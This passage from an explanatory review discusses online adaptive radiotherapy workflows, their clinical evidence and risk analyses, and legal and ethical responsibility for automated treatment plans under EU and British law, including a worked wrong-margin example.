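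In *Bringing online adaptive radiotherapy to a standard C-arm linac*, Groot Koerkamp, Bol and colleagues in Utrecht (2024) adapted 33 of 35 fractions for three patients with bladder cancer, taking 24 minutes on average. In one patient's first fraction, the bladder grew past the top of the planning target volume during the session. The researchers cite an estimate that adapting for bladder cancer must take no more than about 15 minutes to do better than a plan library. With a library, staff prepare several plans in advance for different bladder sizes and pick the best fit each day. They can review these plans without a patient waiting.

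### The template fixes the trade-off in advance

Before the first fraction, a planner sets up a template with the prescription, the margins and the dose goals in order of priority. The Ethos software converts the priorities into fixed weights and uses the template to make a plan on the planning scan, which the physician approves. In *A cone-beam computed tomography based workflow for online adaptive ultra-hypofractionated radiotherapy*, that scan took place about eight days before the first treatment. The software then applies the same template to each day's anatomy. At the console, the physician can only choose between two finished plans. Changing the balance, for example to spare the bladder more and the rectum less, means revising the template for later fractions.

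With daily adaptation, a fixed ranking of priorities can suit a patient one day and not the next. For example, it may work well when the bladder is full but badly when the bladder is half empty and a loop of bowel has dropped beside the target.

Wegener and colleagues put six template problems among their 20 highest risks, including an outdated template and priorities that nobody had adjusted for an unusual patient. Another of the 20, which is easy to overlook, arises when a planner improves the first plan by adjusting its dose-volume curves on screen. The software applies the adjustment only to that plan, so the physician approves the improved version but the patient receives daily plans without the improvement.

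On an MR-linac, planners can change the objectives while the patient waits. Khalifa, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning automated treatment planning for online magnetic resonance guided adaptive radiotherapy*, studied 266 such fractions for 38 men in Toronto, where this stage took an average of 5.4 minutes. The plans met the goal for the median rectal dose in 85.3% of fractions and the main bladder goal in 57.1%. When the researchers replanned the same fractions with an automated planner that learns from past plans, the figures were 99.6% and 77.4%. They suggest that the stored objectives did not always suit the day's anatomy and that the human planners may have given up some organ sparing to save time. However, the automated planner needed 12 to 13 minutes per plan on a slow research server, so it has not yet been shown to do better in the time available.

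### Could a rule choose the plan?

Staff nearly always choose the adapted plan. They chose it in 95% of the Berlin fractions and in 96.9% of 740 fractions for bladder cancer in Jerusalem (Blumenfeld, Levy and colleagues, 2026, *Daily artificial intelligence-assisted adaptive small margin radiotherapy during trimodal therapy*). At Saarland University Medical Center, staff chose the scheduled plan in only three of the 422 prostate cancer fractions analysed (Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues, 2025, *Daily online adaptation enhances target coverage in prostate cancer radiotherapy*).

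Always choosing the adapted plan would therefore match the staff's choice at least 95% of the time. Some clinics already choose largely by rule. The Berlin staff compared both plans with preset dose limits. *Moderately Hypofractionated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Cervical Cancer* describes a policy of putting target coverage first and, if both plans achieve it, picking the one that spares the organs more. The choice can still be unclear under this policy, because one plan may spare the rectum while the other spares the bladder.

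Human judgement matters most in the few fractions where the adapted plan is worse. In Rochester, the usual reason for rejecting an adapted plan was a hot spot, a small region with too much dose. The clinic aims to keep every point at or below 110% of the prescription, but some adapted plans reached 115% and a few came close to 120%. A rule could catch all of those. Physicians also rejected a hot spot of 108% right beside a critical organ, which a rule would be more likely to miss unless someone had written a limit for that location. Nobody seems to have compared a rule with physicians' choices on the same fractions, but a rule that flags doubtful cases for a person would probably work almost as well as having a person review every fraction.

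A bigger problem is that the comparison favours the adapted plan. Staff judge both plans on today's outlines, but the software has optimised only the adapted plan for those outlines. If someone draws the prostate too large, the scheduled plan will seem to miss part of it, even if nothing has moved. Malygina and colleagues found that the prostate outline was more than 15% larger than on the planning scan in 485 of 980 fractions. They attribute this mainly to staff at the daily sessions not always consulting the MRI that helps physicians see the edge of the prostate during planning.

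The researchers left the fractions with an enlarged outline out of their main analysis, along with 70 in which the outline was much smaller. The scheduled plan met the coverage goal for the prostate and the nearest part of the seminal vesicles in 41% of the remaining 422 fractions, compared with 2% of those with an enlarged outline. The adapted plan met the goal in at least 99% of fractions in both groups, but when the outline was enlarged, it may have done so by giving a full dose to healthy tissue. Neither a rule nor a physician who looks only at the dose figures would detect this.

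The scheduled plan may also be worse than a conventional treatment. Zheng and colleagues describe patients whose target included both the prostate bed (where the prostate had been before surgery) and the lymph nodes. Ethos aligns the scheduled plan by maximising the overlap of the whole target. Because the nodes took up more volume than the prostate bed, the prostate bed was misaligned and part of it received too little dose. In a conventional session, therapists could have aligned the prostate bed by hand.

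### When no physician is present

A clinic can adapt treatment for fewer patients if an oncologist must attend every fraction, so several hospitals have tried to hand the work to therapists. Kalinauskaite and colleagues in Berlin had therapists correct the outlines of the prostate and seminal vesicles as well as the nearby organs, and the software then built the target from those outlines. Physicians had to correct the target in 11% of fractions, compared with 61% when therapists corrected only the bladder and rectum. The team concludes that therapists could have handled the other 89% alone.

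Much of the work had moved to the therapists, though. They corrected the automatic prostate outline in 82% of cases, mostly with minor changes, and the total session time did not differ significantly. A physician still approved every plan, so the trial did not test treatment without physician approval.

The best evidence on that comes from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. *Transition from Oncologist- to Therapist-Led MRI-Guided Ultra-Hypofractionated Adaptive Prostate Radiation Therapy* (Moreira, Rosewall and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 men treated in oncologist-led sessions with 88 later patients treated in therapist-led sessions. The therapists were qualified in both radiotherapy and MRI and had completed a three-stage training programme. An oncologist attended the first fraction and came to later ones only if the therapists raised a concern.

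Across 1,158 daily plans, doses to the target, bladder and urethra differed between the two groups by less than one percentage point. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan would still show good coverage if the prostate had been outlined in the wrong place. The prostate's outlined volume changed little during treatment in either group, so therapists probably did not draw it steadily larger, but they could have drawn it the same size in the wrong place.

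Patient outcomes are a more independent test. After three years, 93.5% of the oncologist-led group and 95.0% of the therapist-led group were free of recurrence by blood test, but only 11 men had relapsed in total. Bowel side effects were similar in both groups. During treatment, 27% of the therapist-led group had at least moderate urinary side effects, compared with 9% of the oncologist-led group. Many of these men already had urinary symptoms before treatment (43% compared with 17%), and Moreira and colleagues think this explains the gap. They are probably right about most of it, since the groups no longer differed after treatment ended. But when the researchers adjusted for earlier symptoms and other factors, the remaining difference was only just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). All four recorded severe side effects were also in the therapist-led group, which is too few to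 support a conclusion but enough to justify continued monitoring.

Two smaller studies tested the outlines directly. Moreira, Li and colleagues compared therapists' outlines with oncologists' consensus outlines for patients whose cancer had spread to a few places, and found no clinically significant change in dose (*Feasibility of Therapist‐Driven MR‐Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Disease*). *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of CTV contour adaptations by radiation therapists* reports a minimal effect on dose for prostate targets. Together with the Toronto outcomes, these results are fairly good evidence for therapist-led prostate treatment by specially trained staff. They provide little evidence about clinics without such training, or about targets that are harder to see.

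*Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* describes a more cautious arrangement for 15-fraction lung cancer treatment. A physician leads the first session and at least one a week, and physicists lead the others. The software may move the target outline but not reshape it, and only a physician may redraw it. After each session without a physician, staff check the outlines, the plan and the image match. This check comes too late to correct that day's fraction, but it can stop an error from recurring.

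### Treating on uncorrected outlines

A clinic can save more time by correcting fewer outlines. Huang and colleagues report that junior doctors need about ten minutes to correct the automatic outlines of the pelvic organs. Plans made with corrected and uncorrected outlines did not differ in target coverage or organ dose. Correcting small errors in the outlines of healthy organs may therefore not be worth the wait.

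Extra automatic outlines can add work. *Clinical Implementation of Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Guided Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* describes a breast cancer test in which staff used an outline of the breast to help the software place the target. They had to correct 11 of 25 target outlines with the breast outline and 6 of 25 without it. The clinic stopped using the breast outline, and the time from first to last scan fell below 15 minutes.

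Errors in the target matter more. Guberina and colleagues calculated the effect on dose in their experiment with bladder targets, where physicians left most of the error uncorrected. With a 3 mm margin around the target, 38% of the test areas had an equivalent uniform dose below 95% of the prescription before correction, compared with 23% after 13 physicians' corrections had been combined. With the corrected outlines, widening the margin reduced the share further, to 15% at 5 mm and 8% at 7 mm.

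The researchers had deliberately picked difficult areas, which were small, typically 1.4% of the target. Random errors would also partly average out over a course of treatment, but an error that recurs every day would not. Errors could easily recur if the same software gets the same patient's anatomy wrong each time.

### Checking a plan without measuring it

With the patient on the table, staff cannot run the plan on a measuring device first, so they rely on the second program's dose calculation. In Berlin, at least 95% of the voxels had to agree to within roughly 3% in dose or 2 mm in position, and every adapted plan passed. That pass rate is reassuring only if a faulty plan would have failed. Wegener and colleagues rank tolerances too loose to detect an error as their fourth-highest risk.

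Clinics do not always make even this check before treatment. In Jerusalem, staff ran it at the first fraction and afterwards only when they saw fit. *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5 T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐position workflow* (Liang, Godoy Scripes and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler MR-linac procedure that shifts the plan to the day's target position without new outlines. A physicist spends less than two minutes confirming that the plan has reached the treatment machine correctly. For some patients, the independent calculation comes after the beam is on, to save waiting time.

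In 10 to 15% of the Rochester sessions, the machine output differed from the original plan by more than 20%, often with no obvious change in the patient's anatomy. The clinic's earlier investigation attributed this to random variation in the optimiser and found the dose calculations accurate, so a reviewer can no longer treat an unexpected output as a sign of error.

Clinics therefore rely more on testing the process in advance. Groot Koerkamp and colleagues measured 14 test plans on a phantom, a stand-in for the patient's body, and built safeguards into their software. One risk was that a therapist might deliver the reference plan instead of the day's new one. The team set the reference plan's output to one monitor unit, compared with about a thousand in an ordinary plan, so that even a tired or hurried therapist who chose it by mistake would deliver almost no radiation.

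The risk analyses suggest that adaptation adds the most danger in contouring, which these checks do not test. For full replanning on an MR-linac, Liang and colleagues listed 264 possible failures and singled out 82 as the most serious, of which 46 were in contouring and 16 in planning. Choosing the wrong reference plan can be especially damaging, because the tissue densities, objectives and dose limits all come from it. In their earlier analysis of the position-shift procedure, which has no contouring step, they listed 216 possible failures, 45 of them serious.

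The Würzburg team scored its risks before treating anyone, then recorded what happened over the first 400 adaptive fractions. Staff reported 66 irregularities in adaptive treatment and caught most of them in routine checks. In 24 cases, the software's proposed target was so poor that copying the old outline across worked better. Staff also left out the second scan three times.

The new top risk was that the usual physician would be away and a colleague who did not know the patient would correct the outlines. The team also scored a hypothetical workflow led by therapists, with physicians on call after the first fraction. Its overall risk was about the same, but the top risk fell by almost a fifth, presumably because the same therapists would see the patient every day. These scores are the opinions of eight people about a workflow the hospital had never used, but they fit the Toronto results,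 and together they suggest that knowing the patient may matter as much as being a physician for daily outlines.

### Is adapting worth the shorter review?

The benefit of adapting the plan depends on how much the target moves. *Evaluating the Implementation of fan-beam CT-guided online adaptive re-planning* reports that, in cervical cancer, 95% of the target volume around the uterus received at least 44.1 Gy on average with the scheduled plan and 50.6 Gy with the adapted one. Around the lymph nodes, which hardly move, this dose was about 50.5 Gy with either plan.

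The benefit of adapting also depends on whether the clinic reduces its margins. In 26 of the Jerusalem patients, the scheduled and adapted plans had the same small margins. Adapting raised the share of the planning target volume that received at least 95% of the prescribed dose from 92.9% to 99.3%, but it did not spare the rectum at high doses. The share of the rectum receiving the full dose rose by only half a percentage point, a relative increase of 55%. For the other 11 patients, the scheduled plans had the larger margins that a clinic needs without adaptation. Compared with those plans, adapting lowered the share of the rectum receiving at least 45% of the dose by 20 percentage points. *CBCT based online daily adaptive treatment improves target coverage* likewise reports better coverage but limited protection of the organs in 30 patients with prostate cancer.

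Smaller margins probably help patients. Guberina and colleagues cite randomised trials in prostate cancer in which smaller margins reduced bladder and bowel side effects. Direct evidence for daily adaptation is more limited. The Jerusalem study had no comparison group for side effects or survival, and Shepherd and colleagues list gaps in the clinical evidence among the main obstacles to wider use.

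Clinics gain most from adaptation when they shrink the margin around the target, but that margin would also have covered some errors in the outline. These clinics therefore depend most on the quick review of the target, and would do well to spend more of the available minutes on its outline than on distant organs or on a choice of plan that nearly always goes the same way. Adapting with a careful target review seems worth the risk for a bladder or uterus that changes shape every day, but the case is weak for a prostate if the margins stay the same.

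Shepherd and colleagues also suggest adapting the plan only on days when it would help. In Jerusalem, the scheduled plan with large margins did not adequately cover the clinical target volume in 14% of fractions, so most days might not need a new plan. But staff would still have to outline the target each day to find out whether a new plan was needed, and the clinic would have to keep the larger margins on days when it didn't adapt.

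## Who is responsible for an automated plan?

Someone has to approve every plan, even when the patient is already on the treatment table. In Europe, radiation-protection law determines who, and medical device law sets out what the software's manufacturer has to do beforehand. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human planners in mind, so hospitals have to work out how the rules apply when software makes the whole plan.

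### Who has to decide and sign

*Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) sets minimum radiation safety standards that EU countries must write into national law. Under its chapter on *Medical Exposures*, a practitioner is clinically responsible for each treatment. In radiotherapy, this is normally the radiation oncologist. Staff must plan the dose to each patient's target individually and keep the dose to other tissue as low as they reasonably can without defeating the purpose of the treatment. A medical physics expert must be "closely involved".

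That chapter does not require a person to make the plan. Software that plans from each patient's own scan presumably meets the requirement for individual planning, even if it applies the same ranked goals to everyone. The rule about other tissue is harder to satisfy, because a plan can meet every dose limit and still spare the organs less than it could.

In Great Britain, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* (2017) divide the duties among the practitioner, the operator and the employer. The practitioner decides whether the expected benefit justifies the exposure and must ensure that it is individually planned. Anyone who carries out a practical task, such as a dosimetrist, therapist or physicist, is an operator and is responsible for that task. The employer, usually the organisation that runs the hospital, writes the procedures that set out who may do what. Since October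 2024, the regulations have expressly counted software as equipment, which the employer must test before its first clinical use and regularly afterwards.

Software can't hold any of these roles, since a practitioner must be a registered health professional and an operator must be a person. If a program outlines a rectum, the hospital's procedures therefore determine who is responsible for the outline. The Radiotherapy Board's *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* (2020), guidance from a group of British professional bodies, describes two arrangements for outlines that a dosimetrist draws. The practitioner can review them and take responsibility for them, or the hospital can make the trained dosimetrist responsible under a written protocol. With automatic outlines, the second arrangement works only if someone checks the program's output closely enough to take the dosimetrist's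 place.

Under the Board's guidance, a signature means taking responsibility for one specific task. An operator may approve a plan for a simple standard technique by following a clear protocol, but only a practitioner may approve a plan if balancing risks and benefits might require changing it. A British hospital could therefore let specially trained therapists approve routine automated plans, much as some clinics let them lead daily adaptive sessions. A plan in which the target overlaps much of the rectum should still go to an oncologist. Zhu and colleagues also give large overlaps as an example of when a physician's review should be mandatory.

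The United States has no single law of this kind for X-ray treatment. States regulate the treatment machines, and their rules differ. In practice, a radiation oncologist approves the plan and a medical physicist reviews it. A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that someone failed to meet the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury.

### What the manufacturer has to do

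Planning software is a medical device, so a manufacturer normally needs permission to sell it. According to Zhu and colleagues, most commercial AI products for radiotherapy have reached clinics through the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) or De Novo routes, or similar ones abroad. For a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a trial in patients. De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk products with no equivalent on the market.

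Most of the cleared products do limited tasks that are straightforward for a human to oversee, such as outlining or supporting a planner. The case for their safety depends partly on the clinician who checks the result. That part of the case is weaker than it looks if reviewers can't reliably check something, such as a margin. Zhu and colleagues also describe the predetermined change control plan, a newer arrangement that lets a manufacturer get specified future changes to an AI model cleared in advance. A hospital may then receive a changed planner without a new clearance, and would need to repeat its own tests.

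In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts most medical software above the lowest risk class, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, must assess such software before sale. The European Commission has proposed lower classes for some software. Software that sets a patient's radiation dose seems unlikely to drop to the lowest class, because its errors can cause severe injuries.

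American and European regulators judge a product against its intended use, which the manufacturer states in the labelling and instructions. If a company sells planning software for first-time prostate treatment and a hospital uses it on a man who has had pelvic radiotherapy before, the hospital takes on much of the responsibility for the result. A hospital that writes its own planning software also takes on much of the manufacturer's role.

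Manufacturers also have to plan for mistakes by users. In usability engineering, they work out who will use the product, what mistakes those people could make and which of those could injure someone, then test the design on such users. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer should first design hazards out, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain. Court and colleagues ranked their remedies for wrong margins in the same order, with stored defaults first.

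### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act has a rule on human review of "high-risk" systems. These include AI-based medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. An AI planner will usually be one of these devices.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on automated output.

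Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard here, because a physicist can know about the bias and still be unable to tell a 3 mm margin from a 4 mm one on the screen. The requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system is stricter. If trained reviewers can't judge the margins in an automated plan, one could argue that nobody can effectively oversee that part of it, and that the manufacturer has to add a check.

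No court has had to consider this argument, because the rule does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 August 2028. The Act will cover planners already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

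The oversight rule, as written, may never apply to planning software. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would move medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of products. The Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The proposal was still open to change when the consultant Marcelo Trevino wrote about it in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (September 2026).

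It is also unclear which planners count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation, as Matheson's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* reports, and a recital of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That could exempt a planner that follows a ranked wish-list. But the same guidelines accept the optimisation of a cost function as a possible objective of an AI system, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties points out in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. The July regulation also includes systems "based on search and optimisation" among the types of AI that notified bodies can apply to assess. The Act might therefore cover a planner that predicts dose but not one that follows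 a list, although a wrong margin does the same harm in both.

### What professional bodies advise

Since 2024, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* has given British radiation oncologists specific advice on automatic outlines. Its main principle is that whoever approves an automatic outline is ultimately responsible for its clinical use. That person is usually an oncologist but can be a therapist or dosimetrist if local rules allow it.

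The College attaches conditions to this. Reviewers need training, because checking an outline is a different skill from drawing one. They should check in a structured way, prioritising the places where an error would most affect the dose, and their job plans should include time for it. The hospital should test the software on scans from its own patients before clinical use, then monitor for declining performance and automation bias. The College also suggests asking vendors how they trained their systems.

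This advice also applies to whole plans, but its conditions are harder to meet because the reviewer has more to judge at once. A hospital that shortens the review because planning is faster ignores half of the guidance.

### A wrong margin and a recurrence

Suppose a British hospital uses an automated planner for a man with prostate cancer. Its planning directive requires a margin of 4 mm towards the rectum and 6 mm in every other direction. A dosimetrist who has just switched from a different protocol enters 3 mm in every direction. An oncologist approves the request form. The software makes a plan that meets every goal, because it calculates coverage for a target that is too small. The oncologist and a physicist approve the plan, and four years later the cancer comes back in the prostate.

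As the operator for that step, the dosimetrist is responsible for the entry and could have checked it against the planning directive. However, anyone who types numbers all day will occasionally type a wrong one, and everyone else involved should have expected that.

The oncologist could have noticed the 3 mm margin on the request form or in the finished plan. A glance at the form would have been enough because it stated the figure, whereas the plan showed the margin only as a narrow gap between two outlines. Overlooking it on the form is therefore the more serious lapse, even though the signature on the plan looks more important.

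The physicist may never have seen the form, and Court and colleagues found that few of the physicists they tested could judge a margin from the plan alone. So a competent physicist could easily have missed the error, unless the hospital had assigned them the margin check and given them a tool for it.

The hospital knew that staff could type in any margin. British law requires it to study the risk of accidental exposures in radiotherapy, and that study should cover wrong margins. The hospital could have stored the correct values or had a script compare every plan with the planning directive. It could also have audited the margins of its past plans and discovered the error before the man relapsed, though probably not before his treatment ended.

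The manufacturer can point out that the software did what the user requested and can't reject a 3 mm margin, because some treatments require one. But the manufacturer could have let the hospital store its own margins and warned users who departed from them. The margin experiment was published in September 2026, so a manufacturer would find it hard to call this mistake unforeseeable.

### Did the error cause the recurrence?

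In an English civil claim, the man would have to show that the error more likely than not caused his recurrence. Some men relapse after perfect treatment, and a recurrence caused by the error looks the same as any other. Suppose that 10 in 100 men like him relapse with the correct margin and 12 in 100 with the smaller one. Of those 12, 10 would have relapsed anyway, so the chance that the error caused this man's recurrence is 2 in 12, or 17%. For that chance to pass 50%, the error would have to more than double the risk of relapse.

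His treatment records could change that figure. If the daily images show that his prostate was often more than 3 mm out of place in one direction, and a new scan shows the recurrence on that side, the margin becomes a much more likely cause. If the cancer came back in the middle of the prostate, which received the full dose every day, the margin probably didn't cause it.

English courts have been strict about such odds. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence had delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, let a court presume the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult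 to prove. The patient must still show that the link is likely, and 17% would not be enough.

This is a particular problem for automation, which can repeat one mistake in many patients. If the wrong margin were stored as the default and used to treat 1,000 men, about 120 would relapse, 20 of them because of the error. The hospital would certainly have harmed people, but none of the 120 could prove from the statistics alone that the error caused his relapse.

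Criminal law avoids this problem. The Society of Radiographers' *Radiation regulations* explains that the British regulations are criminal law. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that someone breached a duty, but not that the breach caused a recurrence. Defendants can escape conviction by showing that they took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. As evidence, the Radiotherapy Board suggests documented checks, quality assurance records and up-to-date procedures. A physicist who followed a sensible procedure could probably use this defence, but it would be harder for a hospital that never considered how staff might enter a wrong margin.

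### Who should answer for it?

One view is that the oncologist who signed the plan is fully responsible for it. This gives the patient one person to turn to, and that person had the power to refuse the plan. It also gives reviewers a strong reason to look carefully. Zhu and colleagues compare a good AI system to a resident, a doctor in training who works under supervision. Senior doctors are responsible for their residents' work, but they can ask a resident why the margin is 3 mm, and they learn which residents make careless mistakes.

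British guidance does not go this far. According to the Radiotherapy Board, consultants can't be held responsible for tasks that other duty holders carry out. The Board also considers it inappropriate to sign for something you can't control, aren't trained for, or lack the tools to complete. By that standard, a reviewer with only an on-screen ruler should not sign for the margin.

Under an old principle in ethics, people are to blame only for what they could have known and controlled. If responsibility follows the actual ability to prevent or detect a fault, much of it shifts in this case from the reviewers to the hospital and the manufacturer. They had months to think about wrong margins, while the physicist had minutes and was looking for dozens of other problems.

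The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when this principle is ignored. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. If the hospital disciplined the physicist and changed nothing else, the next dosimetrist could type 3 mm into the same box.

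Defenders of the signature can reply that clinicians can refuse to sign, ask for the request form, or insist on a margin check before the hospital buys the software. Someone who knows that nobody can verify the margins but keeps approving plans is at fault for that, even if missing any particular margin is excusable. This reply is convincing when the reviewer is the head of physics, who can stop the software being used, but much less so for a junior physicist who has no say in purchasing and whose refusal would delay a day's treatments.

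The incentive argument also has a limit, because blame improves a review only if more effort catches more errors. More effort would probably catch the wrong prescription in the margin experiment, since a reviewer could find it by comparing two numbers. But reviewers afraid of blame would mostly raise more false alarms about margins.

A third possibility is to divide the responsibility in advance. The manufacturer would answer for foreseeable mistakes by users and for disclosing the software's limits. The hospital would answer for commissioning (testing and set-up before clinical use) and for later audits. Each member of staff would answer for the checks that the hospital had assigned to them and made possible. The danger is that everyone would have a partial excuse and nobody would answer to the patient. British law already partly solves this, because employers remain legally responsible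 for safe procedures even when they delegate the work. The patient could deal with the hospital, which could then pursue the manufacturer.

Dividing responsibility seems the best of these arrangements, provided the hospital answers for any error nobody else could have caught. Each party's share then depends on the case. If the hospital had left the margin box empty for every patient and had no check, it should bear most of the responsibility. If it had stored the right margins and the dosimetrist overrode them and dismissed an alert, the dosimetrist should bear most of it. If the physicist had a working margin tool and skipped it, the physicist shares the blame. If the manufacturer had known of similar mistakes at other hospitals and told nobody, it may deserve more blame than anyone who signed the plan.

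### Records, and what the patient learns

None of this can be settled without good records. British hospitals must keep an inventory of their software with the company, the product name, the current version, and the years in which they first installed the product and began using that version. That is useful, but it may not show which version was used to plan treatment for the man in the example. When he relapses four years later, the current version may be different, and a year is too imprecise if the hospital updated the software twice in it.

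Investigators would need the individual patient's records. The most important is the request form as submitted, with the names of the people who filled it in and approved it. Investigators would also need the exact version of the software and of its template or ranked goals, the plan as the software first produced it, any later changes, and any alerts a user dismissed. The Radiotherapy Board recommends personal passwords and time-stamped entries, which would show who approved what and when. The daily images matter too because they may be the only evidence of where the prostate lay. Hospitals have to keep all these records for many years because prostate cancer can return long after treatment.

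Records can also protect reviewers, because a log showing that a physicist had 40 plans to check in one day is as much evidence about the hospital's staffing as about the physicist.

The EU directive requires the practitioner or the referring clinician to ensure, where practicable, that patients receive adequate information about the benefits and risks of the radiation before treatment. British regulations leave this to the employer's procedures and do not name who must do it, as the Society of Radiographers' *Communicating Radiation Benefit and Risk Information to Individuals Under IR(ME)R* notes. Neither the directive nor the regulations specifically require anyone to mention that software made the plan. A patient may reasonably want to know this, but would probably learn more from hearing who checks the plan and what happens if the checker finds a mistake.

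British hospitals must tell a patient about any clinically significant unintended exposure and share the outcome of the analysis. They must also investigate when a radiotherapy dose may have been significantly too low, and notify the inspectorate unless they can rule this out beyond reasonable doubt. It is debatable whether the 3 mm margin would trigger either duty. The prostate may have received its full dose on most days, so the hospital could conclude in good faith that the error was too small to report. The man would then never learn of it, although he has the most reason to ask whether it mattered. A hospital that finds a wrong margin in an audit would do better to tell the patient anyway and explain that nobody can be sure what difference it made.
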